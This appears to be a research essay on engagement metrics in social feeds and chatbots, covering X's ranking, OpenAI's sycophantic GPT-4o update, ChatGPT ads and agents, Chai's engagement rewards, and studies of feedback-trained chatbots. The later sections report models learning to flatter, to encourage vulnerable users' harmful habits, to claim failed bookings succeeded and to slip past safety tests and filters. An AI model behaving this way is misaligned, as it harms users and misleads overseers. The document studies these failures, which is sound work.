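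Later research points to replies as one source of the mismatch. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh et al., 2026) studied 715 American users of X in autumn 2024. Posts from the accounts people followed tended to reflect their stated values, but the posts that the algorithm amplified tended to go against them. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), yet they seemed to influence the algorithm heavily. People often reply to posts they object to, and the system then shows them more. The study was observational, so it can't prove that this loop caused the mismatch. However, Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, confirmed that predicting replies had been the largest cause of users seeing "ragebait". Bier said that X had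 since multiplied the weight of predicted replies by 15 for posts by friends, which reduced the problem by an order of magnitude. On this account, X made a large improvement while still using engagement as a signal, by treating replies to friends differently from replies to strangers.

### Quality scores, surveys and who comes back

Most large platforms add other signals to predicted engagement. A quality score rates a post independently of who sees it, for example by how likely it is to be spam or clickbait. Many participants in the workshop had found that posts with high predicted engagement scored worse on quality. A platform that promotes quality therefore loses some clicks, but the evidence Cunningham and colleagues assembled suggests that it may regain them later.

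Facebook removed several quality terms from the ranking formula for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than everyone else. YouTube's results also reversed over time when it demoted tabloid-style videos. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had recovered after three months and exceeded that of a comparison group. Platforms typically test a new feature for one or two weeks before launching it. A test that short would have favoured the clickbait in both cases, misleading even a company that cared only about keeping its users for years.

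Surveys have also spread, and five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used people's answers about individual posts in ranking. These answers come from a random sample, whereas a small minority of very active users produces most of the likes and comments. But the answers are scarce and hard to predict. One platform reported a correlation of around 0.2 between its model's predictions and people's answers, so the model accounted for about 4% of the variation. Wording also affects how useful the answers are. When platforms ask whether a post was "worth your time", so many people choose four or five out of five that the answers barely distinguish a decent post from an excellent one. YouTube at one point tried a scale from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding".

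Even a weak signal can be useful across billions of posts. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook used predicted answers to its "worth your time" question to rank political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Several platforms said at the workshop that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but in 2024 Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence of this correlation.

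Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a model for short videos that learns from a survey in the feed. Meta asks users "How well does this video match your interests?", as quoted in PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026). According to Social Media Today, the earlier system matched people's true interests only 48.3% of the time. Meta reports that the new model raised engagement, retention and satisfaction together, so the company can adopt it without choosing between engagement and satisfaction. However, users rate their interest while they are still scrolling, so the survey could miss an hour that they regret the next morning.

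Letting users set their own preferences has achieved less, mainly because so few do. On most platforms, only a few percent use any control beyond following accounts. Instagram has extended a feature for choosing topics to its main feed (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*). Prompts and more visible buttons can help, and one platform increased use of its controls as much as tenfold. Controls that affect what other people see also invite abuse, for instance when users report posts they disagree with to push them down.

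*Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) took a more thorough approach, building feeds from long interviews with participants about what they wanted. Participants preferred these feeds to the baseline in 48% of comparisons and preferred the baseline in 29%. In another group, who specified their feeds through a structured manual process, 33% preferred the result and 28% preferred the baseline. The interviews seem to have drawn out wishes that the manual process missed.

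### Experiments on live feeds

Researchers outside social media companies can now rearrange people's real feeds with a browser extension. In an experiment on X published in *Science* in 2025, Piccardi and colleagues showed some users fewer posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. After ten days, these users felt about two points warmer towards the other party, relative to their own, on a 100-point scale. They also spent slightly less time on X and liked fewer posts, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, so a company that judged the new ranking by engagement would have rejected it.

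In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative rankings with 9,386 desktop users of Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US presidential election. Two of the rankings favoured posts that showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of those also pushed down insults and outrage. Two others replaced political posts, one with posts that challenged stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans and the other with posts likely to interest both groups. The last added news from reliable and politically varied sources.

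Taken together, the five rankings reduced the gap between people's feelings about the two parties by 1.5 points. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X, so a change that benefits society doesn't always reduce a platform's engagement. The extension couldn't change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, so these figures don't show what would happen there.

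However, users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 SD, mainly in the groups that received extra news or posts challenging stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that negative news and contradiction can be unpleasant, and that the new posts may have displaced ones that people valued. They found no effect on well-being. In this experiment, time spent, users' own assessments and the researchers' chosen social goal did not change together, so a platform would have to decide which to prioritize.

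The simplest alternative is to show the newest posts first. Australia's government has moved to make this the default, according to *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* (Hutchinson, 2026). In a September 2026 YouGov poll, *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, 46% of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26% preferred algorithmic ones. Among the heaviest users, 38% preferred chronological feeds and 44% preferred algorithmic ones. Heavy users may get real value from ranking, or people who like ranked feeds may end up using them a lot.

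When Facebook and Instagram assigned some users to chronological feeds in 2020, those users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram over the next three months. But the share of posts from untrustworthy sources in their feeds rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, probably because the normal ranking included quality scores that the chronological version left out. A company that drops its quality scores along with its engagement metric may lose some of its protection against bad content.

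Some of an algorithm's effects can last after it is turned off. In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Gauthier and colleagues switched X users between the algorithmic and chronological feeds. The algorithm led people to follow more right-leaning accounts, and Graham, a communication scholar at Queensland University of Technology, points out that they kept following those accounts after returning to the chronological feed. The accounts a user follows can therefore partly reflect the old metric, which makes it harder to infer from them what the user wants.

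### Why platforms keep using engagement data

Netflix's early recommendations relied on star ratings, but Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement* recounts that designers turned to behaviour, such as clicks and viewing time, because it was hard to get people to rate everything they read or watched. Behavioural data is available for every user and every item, including a video uploaded an hour ago. Platforms that use surveys still rely on this data, along with other signals, to predict how people would have answered.

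*Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023) argues that platforms also rank by engagement because it keeps people coming back. It cites experiments in which users with ranked feeds had substantially higher long-run retention than users with unranked ones. People might be expected to tire, over months or years, of feeds that merely tricked them into one more click, so the higher retention is reasonable evidence that ranked feeds offer something of value. It isn't conclusive, because in the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, a user can keep visiting a platform that is worth using while still staying much longer than they would like.

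Faking engagement on a large scale is fairly hard, because watching a video takes much longer than giving it five stars, and a platform can look for accounts that behave like machines. Attracting real engagement with worthless material is much easier. In 2019 Facebook found that foreign administrators, mostly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of its most popular pages and groups for African Americans, Christians and Native Americans. They mainly reposted other people's content that had already done well. The clicks and comments came from real users, so a search for fake accounts would not have exposed the problem.

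Engagement also partly reflects what people value. Participants in the Twitter audit slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, and YouTube finds that people are on average more satisfied with videos they like or share. But users recognise exceptions, and in research by Mozilla, people described watching "guilty pleasures" and clickbait that they didn't want YouTube to recommend again. Former platform employees writing in Lawfare disagree that companies optimise for engagement alone, and the widespread use of quality scores and surveys supports them. The more practical dispute is over how much weight engagement should have for a given kind of content. Platforms have already begun to vary that weight. Besides Facebook, two companies at the 2024 workshop reported using a modified ranking for posts about politics and health.

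## ChatGPT and the aim that users leave having done what they came for

OpenAI also tracks what its users like and how often they come back, even though ChatGPT has no feed to rank. In April 2025, a version of the chatbot did better on both measures, but the company withdrew it within days.

### The GPT-4o update

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trained updates to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, partly by reinforcement learning. The reward signals included whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe, and whether users liked it. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. This was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the new signal and the update's other changes, which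 involved memory and fresher data, together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but an example with invented numbers shows how individually harmless changes can add up to a bad result. Suppose a user asks about a poor business idea. An honest reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on expected thumbs ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If thumbs ratings make up a fifth of the total reward, the honest reply scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.66. If a second change raises their share to two fifths, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. The order flips at one third, so a test of the first change alone would find nothing wrong.

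Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reconstructed what happened next in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had made many candidate versions and kept a handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, a version that employees called HH stood out because users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily. By then, the team under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, treated daily and weekly return rates as an important measure. When the team began tracking use in early 2023, some colleagues had asked why it mattered whether people used the product at all.

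HH also had to pass a "vibe check" by Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which said HH felt off. HH pushed too hard to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. According to OpenAI, some testers worried about tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Three employees told the Times that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. On either account, OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its launch process and trusted the favourable numbers over the testers' doubts.

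OpenAI started the launch on Thursday, 24 April, and completed it the next day. Users complained immediately. When one of them mockingly proposed a café for soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI found that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday the company changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began a rollback that took about a day.

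*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, described the restored version as more balanced. That version, called GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained about "the last couple of" updates. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have meant losing gains in mathematics, science and coding.

The A/B tests were poorly suited to catching the error because they compared versions on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and OpenAI had just trained HH to earn good thumbs ratings. Return rates came from a different source but also favored HH. The tests may even have correctly measured what most people liked, since the complaints came from the most vocal users. In that case, the mistake was treating users' liking as the goal. Researchers have produced related problems in the laboratory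 by training chatbots on user feedback, so the risk is not limited to OpenAI.

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to block launches over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should do more to reduce flattery that users tire of than flattery they continue to enjoy.

### Retention without a retention reward

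A/B testing could have pushed ChatGPT towards whatever brings users back even if OpenAI had never used thumbs ratings as a reward. An update to a language model tends to change behaviour that its engineers weren't thinking about. If a company ships only the updates that do well on retention, the accidental changes it keeps will tend to be those that help retention, whether or not anyone intends this.

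Better answers improve retention, but they are hard to produce. A model can also keep users by agreeing with them, adding a question to an answer that was already complete, encouraging them to think of it as a friend, or presenting a guess as fact so that they don't try a competitor. It might also recommend a paid upgrade when a rival offers the same feature free.

Selection through A/B tests is weak, however. A decision to ship or reject an update carries at most one bit of information, whereas reinforcement learning can score a huge number of individual responses. A/B tests were therefore probably not a major influence on chatbots' behaviour up to late 2025.

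Choosing the best of several candidates, as OpenAI did with HH, selects more strongly. Suppose a candidate's effect on retention is the sum of its usefulness and its flattery, which vary independently and by equal amounts. Of five candidates, the one with the best retention will then average about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean on both. If the company starts each new round from the previous winner, with fresh variation of the same size, usefulness and flattery will each have risen by about four standard deviations after five rounds. The product will seem to be improving because it has become more useful. A separate test for flattery would let the company reject the most flattering candidates before comparing retention.

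Running experiments more often would also strengthen the selection. In September 2025 OpenAI bought Statsig, a company that makes A/B testing software, and made its founder chief technology officer for applications.

### The statement of August 2025

On 4 August 2025, OpenAI said that "instead of measuring success by time spent or clicks", it cares more about whether users leave having done what they came for. It added that spending less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked. The company still tracks another engagement metric, whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that they find the product useful.

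OpenAI does not explain in the statement how it finds out whether users have done what they came for, or whether the answer affects training. Simply asking users would bring back the weakness that caused the April incident, because someone who has just been told that their business plan is brilliant may sincerely report that they got what they wanted.

Some of OpenAI's own examples are easier to check than others. A user who wants to understand lab results could take a short quiz, or ask a doctor whether ChatGPT's explanation was right. A user who feels stuck and wants help untangling their thoughts has no obvious finishing point. If someone asks "Should I break up with my boyfriend?", OpenAI wants ChatGPT to help them think the decision through without giving an answer. A literal task completion metric would count that as a failure because ChatGPT didn't do what the user asked.

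OpenAI also began suggesting breaks during long sessions, which it would have little reason to do if it only wanted people to spend more time in ChatGPT. The pop-up offered two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". Neither suited someone who wanted to stop but hadn't been helped, so OpenAI would overestimate its success if it counted clicks on "This was helpful" as completed tasks.

### Whether subscriptions align OpenAI with its users

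OpenAI argued that its goals match those of its users, because people whom ChatGPT really helps will want it to do more and will subscribe "for the long haul". This argument has considerable merit. As in the tax example, a longer session adds to the company's costs but not to its revenue. Subscribers can also cancel and move to a competitor. Flattery may please them briefly, but if it leads them into a bad investment, they have a reason to leave. The April incident is consistent with this argument, since users objected to an obviously flattering model and OpenAI quickly withdrew it.

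The argument depends on subscribers noticing poor service and being free to leave. Leaving becomes harder as ChatGPT accumulates memories of a user and access to other accounts. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe connections to email, calendars and bank accounts, among others. These connections make the product more useful, but they also mean some people will stay because switching is a nuisance.

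People may also come back because they have become dependent, and a return rate would count many of them among ChatGPT's most satisfied users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe people who used ChatGPT for many hours every day while it reinforced their delusions. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with it. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. A study by OpenAI and MIT found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, although this doesn't by itself show whether heavy use led to those outcomes or the reverse.

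OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to it. If that estimate is roughly right, this kind of dependence explains little of the return traffic, which supports OpenAI's view that people mostly come back because the product is useful. It also means that the return rate would barely change if the company made life much better or worse for all 1.2 million people.

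### Code Orange

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. A comparison by Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. But some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend.

In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange", according to four employees with access to the company's Slack. He wrote that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. That month, Altman said OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems and was ready to make ChatGPT friendlier again.

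The number of daily users depends on how many people use a product and how often they come:

average daily users = weekly users × average days of use per week ÷ 7

A product with 700 weekly users who each come on 3 days a week averages 300 users a day. To reach 315, it could attract 35 more people with the same habits or get the existing 700 to come on an average of 3.15 days a week. Making the product more useful could lead to either. But average daily users also rise when an assistant leaves someone needing reassurance tomorrow, and fall when it sorts out their insurance so well that they don't need to ask again.

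The reporting suggests that OpenAI was trying to raise a number it had presented two months earlier as evidence of usefulness, though it does not establish that engineers changed the model to meet the target. By Goodhart's law, trying to raise the number makes it weaker evidence of usefulness.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

The subscription argument doesn't apply to people who pay nothing. In January 2026, OpenAI announced ads for the free version and for Go, a plan that costs $8 a month in the US, in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*. It promised that ads would not influence answers, that advertisers would not see conversations, and that people could always pay for a version without ads. It also stated, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT," and said it would put users' trust and experience ahead of revenue.

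The first ads appeared in the US in February. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how the system matches ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and earlier interactions with ads. Someone researching recipes may see an ad for a meal kit, labeled and visibly separate from the answer. During the test, OpenAI did not show ads to users who said they were under 18 or whom it predicted to be under 18, and it kept ads away from the topics of health, mental health and politics. Its advertising policy also rules out ads in certain conversations about personal hardship or emotional vulnerability. Users of the free version could turn ads off if they accepted fewer daily messages.

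ChatGPT's ad business grew quickly. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported at the end of August that ads were bringing in revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion. By 21 October, the ad platform covered 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used it, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

Critics doubt that the promises will hold. An article from the University of Sydney (2026) describes a structural conflict of interest, because advertising rewards platforms for maximising engagement. A columnist in Advisor Perspectives (2026) thought the pledge about time spent would be harder to keep than those on answers and privacy. dfewer, in *Advertising Will Change AI*, argues that the advertiser becomes a second customer, with more money to spend than the user. These arguments identify an incentive, but they are not evidence that ChatGPT's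 answers have changed.

The strength of the incentive depends on what advertisers pay for. In most campaigns they now pay per click or use bidding that aims for a particular outcome, such as a sale. Neither method directly rewards OpenAI for extra minutes, but both reward it for having more conversations in which an ad can appear, and it can increase those without making any of them longer. Doing so is compatible with both OpenAI's pledge not to optimise for time spent and its continued interest in users returning daily.

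The "outcome" in such a campaign is also the advertiser's. If someone asks whether an old television needs replacing and learns that a new cable will fix it, the user has done what they came for, but the television shop has sold nothing. OpenAI's promise that ads don't influence answers should protect this user. Outsiders could try to verify it by comparing answers on accounts with and without ads. But according to the October release notes, the free version and Go use a smaller model, GPT-6 Luna, while the ad-free plans use GPT-6 Sol, so a difference in the answers could come from the model rather than the ads.

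OpenAI has since introduced a visual ad format that can appear while ChatGPT generates an image (*Building advertising for the way people use AI*, 2026). Schoon (2026) describes it in *ChatGPT is adding new ads* as bringing advertising to the processing time between prompts. The format can earn money from time that people would have spent waiting anyway, so it doesn't require longer sessions. But it makes waiting valuable to OpenAI, which it isn't when the user pays by subscription.

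Ads could also make ChatGPT worse at finishing tasks without changing how it answers. Ji and colleagues cite a survey of 1,000 American users of AI assistants in which 27% said advertising would make them less willing to use personalisation. If people withhold details because they don't want ads based on them, the assistant has less information to use. In the same model of the market, however, ad revenue can grow without more advertising per person. Cheaper computing can lead a company to improve its service and show fewer ads, and the better service can make each remaining ad worth more.

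### Dots and work outside the app

OpenAI observed in August 2025 that an agent could book a doctor's appointment or summarise an inbox without the user being in the app. On 29 September 2026 it launched dots, agents that work continuously on goals their users set. Users connect apps and decide what a dot may do on its own. The dot works on a dedicated cloud computer between conversations and brings results back for review. At first only some of the more expensive plans included dots. Altman told Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, that this was because they need a lot of computing power. On 2 December OpenAI extended them to the cheaper Plus plan. Dots can sign in to websites, and Plus users in the US can have ChatGPT complete purchases they approve.

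Time spent is a poor measure of this kind of product, since a dot may work all night for someone who reads the result in a minute. Task completion seems more suitable, but somebody still has to decide when a task is complete. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper. It checks the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request. OpenAI could count the task as complete when the dot submits the request, when the shop accepts it or when the money arrives. Submission is the easiest to record, but the user doesn't have the $300 until the money arrives. The user's approval doesn't show that the task is complete, because it comes before anyone knows whether the shop will pay.

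Other jobs, such as watching for apartments that fit a budget, have no natural end. Dots also look for ways to help before the user asks, so there may be no request to judge them against. A dot that picks its own tasks could raise its completion rate by picking easy ones.

In late October OpenAI began letting some American subscribers text with their dots, which can also text first when they have news. A text about an apartment listed ten minutes ago could be the most useful thing the product does all month. But it is also a notification, and companies have long used notifications to bring people back to their apps. If OpenAI counted everyone who replied as active that day, daily use would rise even if no one found a home.

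The measures in OpenAI's advertising announcements don't resolve this. In March 2026 it reported that ads had no impact on its consumer trust metrics and that users dismissed few ads. In August it said its measures of trust, relevance and overall experience had remained strong, but gave no figures. Trust is a doubtful substitute for completed tasks, since people may also trust a chatbot that flatters them. Business buyers, for whom OpenAI has a separate scorecard, can compare an agent's work with their own records. For a consumer's dot, OpenAI could follow a random sample of refund requests until the shops had paid or refused, and publish the share that ended with money in the user's account.

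## Chatbots trained on conversation length and user ratings

OpenAI says it does not optimise ChatGPT for time spent. Chai Research, which runs an app where people chat with bots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters, has openly optimised for engagement and published results showing what the company gained. Researchers studying what such training can do to users have relied mostly on simulations and, more recently, on the ratings people give to real conversations.

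### The Chai experiment

Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, assumed that people who find a chatbot captivating will talk to it for longer and come back more often. Their chatbot was GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model far weaker than current ones, further trained on novels and other literature. They took 50 million partial conversations from the app and labelled each reply by what the user did next, instead of paying people to rate the replies. One version counted a reply as engaging if the user kept talking, another if the user didn't press the button that asks for a different reply, and a third only if both were true.

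A second, much smaller model learned to predict these labels. Engineers call this a reward model because its prediction serves as the reward. For each user message, GPT-J produced four candidate replies and the app sent the one with the highest predicted engagement. This selection didn't change GPT-J, so it was a milder intervention than reinforcement learning, which Irvine and colleagues saw as a later step.

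They then ran an A/B test for thirty days on separate groups of new users, with at least 10,000 people in each group. One group had no reward model, and the table shows how the others compared with it:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Requests for a different reply | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User keeps talking | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| User accepts the reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
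| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, and the paper gives no baseline. If 10% of the comparison group still used the app on day 30, a 30% gain would raise that to 13%. According to the abstract, conversation length rose by up to 70%, and this "translates to" a more than 30% rise in retention. The results don't support that link, since the version with the 30% gain in retention made conversations only 17% longer. The largest increase in length in the results section is 54%, and nearly a third of that came from switching to a different chatbot.

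In the second row, choosing replies that users would accept barely lengthened conversations, but it raised retention about twice as much as choosing replies that kept them talking. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) reports that among users of Zo, an earlier Microsoft chatbot, those with the longest conversations had fewer of them, and those with the most conversations had shorter ones. The Zo data are only correlational, but both results suggest that a company that wants users to return may have a commercial reason not to maximise conversation length.

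Chai's averages leave out every conversation of more than 100 messages. This makes statistical sense, because a few very long conversations can make an average unstable. On one day in October 2022, half of the app's 531,044 conversations had ten messages or fewer, but about 500 had more than 5,000. However, the cutoff also removes the conversations in which heavy use is most likely to be a problem, and a conversation that grows from 90 messages to 110 drops out of the average instead of raising it.

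Irvine and colleagues measured conversation length, requests for another reply, star ratings and retention. They did not measure whether users felt better or worse or regretted the time they spent, and they did not analyse how the chosen replies differed from the rejected ones. Users could have stayed longer because the characters were funnier or because they were clingier. The experiment therefore shows that an engagement reward increases engagement among real users, but not that it does so through manipulation.

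Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) note in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm happened on some of the only platforms publicly known to optimise for user feedback, including Chai's. They think the training could have contributed, but the overlap doesn't prove it. Chai still treats engagement as a goal. Its undated *Applied Research* page names engagement and monetization as metrics that improve when the company makes its AI better.

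### Learning from simulated users

Williams and colleagues wanted to find out what a chatbot learns when its reward comes from its users. Repeatedly deploying a possibly harmful chatbot to real people would have been expensive and ethically questionable, so they used language models to play the users. The training worked like this:

1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 130,000 openings for conversations, such as a message from someone struggling to give up smoking.
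2. The chatbot replied. It was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely.
3. Another language model took the user's point of view and rated the reply from 1 to 10.
4. The highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations received a simulated thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth a thumbs-down. Out of 160 conversations, that makes ten of each.
5. An algorithm called KTO, which needs only good and bad examples, made replies like the first group more likely and replies like the second group less likely.
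6. The updated chatbot started a new round, and training continued until the ratings stopped rising.

The researchers did this in four settings:

| Setting | What the simulated user rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Approval of a harmful habit, such as gambling | To encourage the habit |
| Action advice | A good experience after trying something risky | To leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
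| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |
| Booking assistance | A conversation without errors | To hide that the booking tool had failed |

The original model was almost entirely safe, except in some of the action advice conversations, but the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, which had up to 27 billion parameters.

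At first, all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour. That is especially unrealistic for therapy conversations, since many people would value being talked out of a harmful habit. Williams and colleagues therefore created a mixed population in which only some users wanted encouragement for their harmful habits. The chatbot could read notes about each user, and these described this group as gullible or overdependent on its advice. Even when such users made up only 2% of the population, the chatbot learned to encourage their habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

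Training on user ratings favours a chatbot that answers vulnerable users differently. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 users are vulnerable and give a thumbs-up only to encouragement, while the other 980 give one only to good advice. A chatbot that gives everyone good advice gets 980 thumbs-up, and one that encourages everyone gets 20. A chatbot that can tell the groups apart and give each the answer it wants gets all 1,000. The company would see its approval rate rise from 98% to 100%. If it read 50 conversations at random, there would be a 36% chance that none of them involved a vulnerable user.

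The chatbot learned to target vulnerable users even without notes that called them gullible. In one variation, vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the chatbot learned to use the colour as a cue. In another, both groups started with identical messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by their later messages. It made more mistakes in this variation, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with the others.

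Common safety tests didn't detect the problem. Williams and colleagues ran two tests for sycophancy and one for toxic language, and the chatbot trained on users of whom 2% were vulnerable scored the same as the original model. The tests didn't include the cues that triggered its harmful behaviour.

### Two attempts to fix the training

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety training into every round. This had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when safety examples made up as much as three quarters of the training data. But it improved the chatbot's scores on the safety tests, which could lead a company to believe it had solved the problem.

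The researchers then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove the harmful ones before training. To identify harmful conversations, they tried giving it a simple instruction, a long list of principles and a five-point scale of harm. In a fourth version, they used the rejected conversations as bad examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions consistently worked best.

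The filter failed for different reasons in different settings. In therapy talk and political questions, it removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. In action advice and booking assistance, the filter missed many subtle attempts to influence the user. This happened in booking assistance even though the researchers had told the filter that customers couldn't see error messages and that hiding an error was deception.

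### The booking that failed

Booking assistance is the closest of the four settings to a product judged by completed tasks. In one conversation, a user wants three tickets to *Hamilton* as an anniversary surprise for their parents. The chatbot calls the ticketing tool, which returns an error because its database is down. The user sees only the chatbot's messages, not the error.

The simulated user tended to give the chatbot a low rating when it admitted an error. The chatbot learned to claim that a failed booking had succeeded, or to act as if it hadn't tried yet and ask for more details. It also learned to talk users out of their plans, for instance by asking if they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. Filtering the training data stopped the outright lies, but the chatbot then relied more on discouraging users from booking, which is harder to detect.

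The instructions made hiding the error easier. They included a statement that users wouldn't know about an error unless the chatbot mentioned it, and a directive to make sure users had a great experience. But they also prohibited giving ticket details unless the tool had worked, so a made-up booking broke an explicit rule.

Suppose the company stopped asking users to rate the chatbot and asked them whether their task was complete. After a tool failure, the results might look like this:

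| What the chatbot does | Rating | User's answer | Reservation exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admits the error | Low | Not done | No |
| Claims success | High | Done | No |
| Talks the user out of it | Fairly high | No longer needed | No |

The new question still rewards lying, because the user answers it based on the same false message. The chatbot can also gain by talking people out of booking if the company doesn't count withdrawn requests. Suppose the tool fails for ten users out of 100. If the chatbot admits it each time, the completion rate is 90%. If the chatbot instead persuades those ten to drop their plans and the company excludes their requests, the rate is 90 out of 90, or 100%.

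The company could instead count a booking only if the theatre's own records contain a matching reservation. A false claim would then earn nothing, and the chatbot would have a reason to try again when the tool fails only temporarily.

Independent verification would remove the reward for lying, but admitting the error would earn nothing either. If the company continued to add users' ratings to the reward, lying would again earn more than admitting the error. To prevent this, the company could also compare what the chatbot told the user with the theatre's records. Suppose a real reservation earns one point, a false claim loses one point, and a good rating adds up to half a point. Lying about a failed booking would then earn at most −0.5 points, while admitting the error would earn zero or slightly more.

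Under this scheme, the tool would still score higher by talking the user out of the booking than by reporting the error, because persuasion involves no false claim and earns a better rating. To prevent this, the company would have to count the abandoned request as unfinished and ignore the rating whenever the tool had failed. Asking the user again after the show would expose a false claim that the seats were booked, since the theatre would have turned the family away, but it probably wouldn't help someone who had been persuaded not to go and never learned about the error.

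### Do simulated users exaggerate the problem?

An obvious objection is that Williams and colleagues built the problem into their experiment. They instructed a model to play a vulnerable overspender who wanted approval for overspending. In the action advice scenario, users who took the risk always had a good experience. The booking tool failed every time. It isn't very surprising that a chatbot trained under these conditions learned to behave badly.

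Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, but say they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not how common it would be. They add that, given the 2% result, only a small minority of real users would need to give this kind of feedback for the behaviour to emerge. Users might do so because they like being agreed with, because they rate an answer before its consequences appear, or because they can't see what the chatbot did.

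This reply is more convincing for bookings than for therapy talk, because anyone who can't see an error message can be misled about it, however sensible they are. In therapy talk, real vulnerable people probably reward bad advice less consistently than the simulated ones did, and the experiment doesn't show how much inconsistency would stop the chatbot from learning to target them.

Williams and colleagues also cited *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), a study with human participants that examined reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers usually train a reward model to imitate people's judgments, then use it to train the chatbot. In one of the study's tasks, the chatbot chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. People hired for the study had three minutes to decide which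 answer was right and could consult the story. In the other task, students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run their own tests.

Training barely changed the chatbot's accuracy, but people approved of its work more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points depending on the task and the reward. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41% to 65% in one version of the reading task and by 18 percentage points in programming. The chatbot had learned to invent evidence from the story and to write faulty programs that passed the few simple tests people tended to run.

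Later work casts doubt on how far this result applies to normal training. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) found that the training code had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model hadn't received the story. The chatbot therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model could score the chatbot's arguments only on how plausible they sounded.

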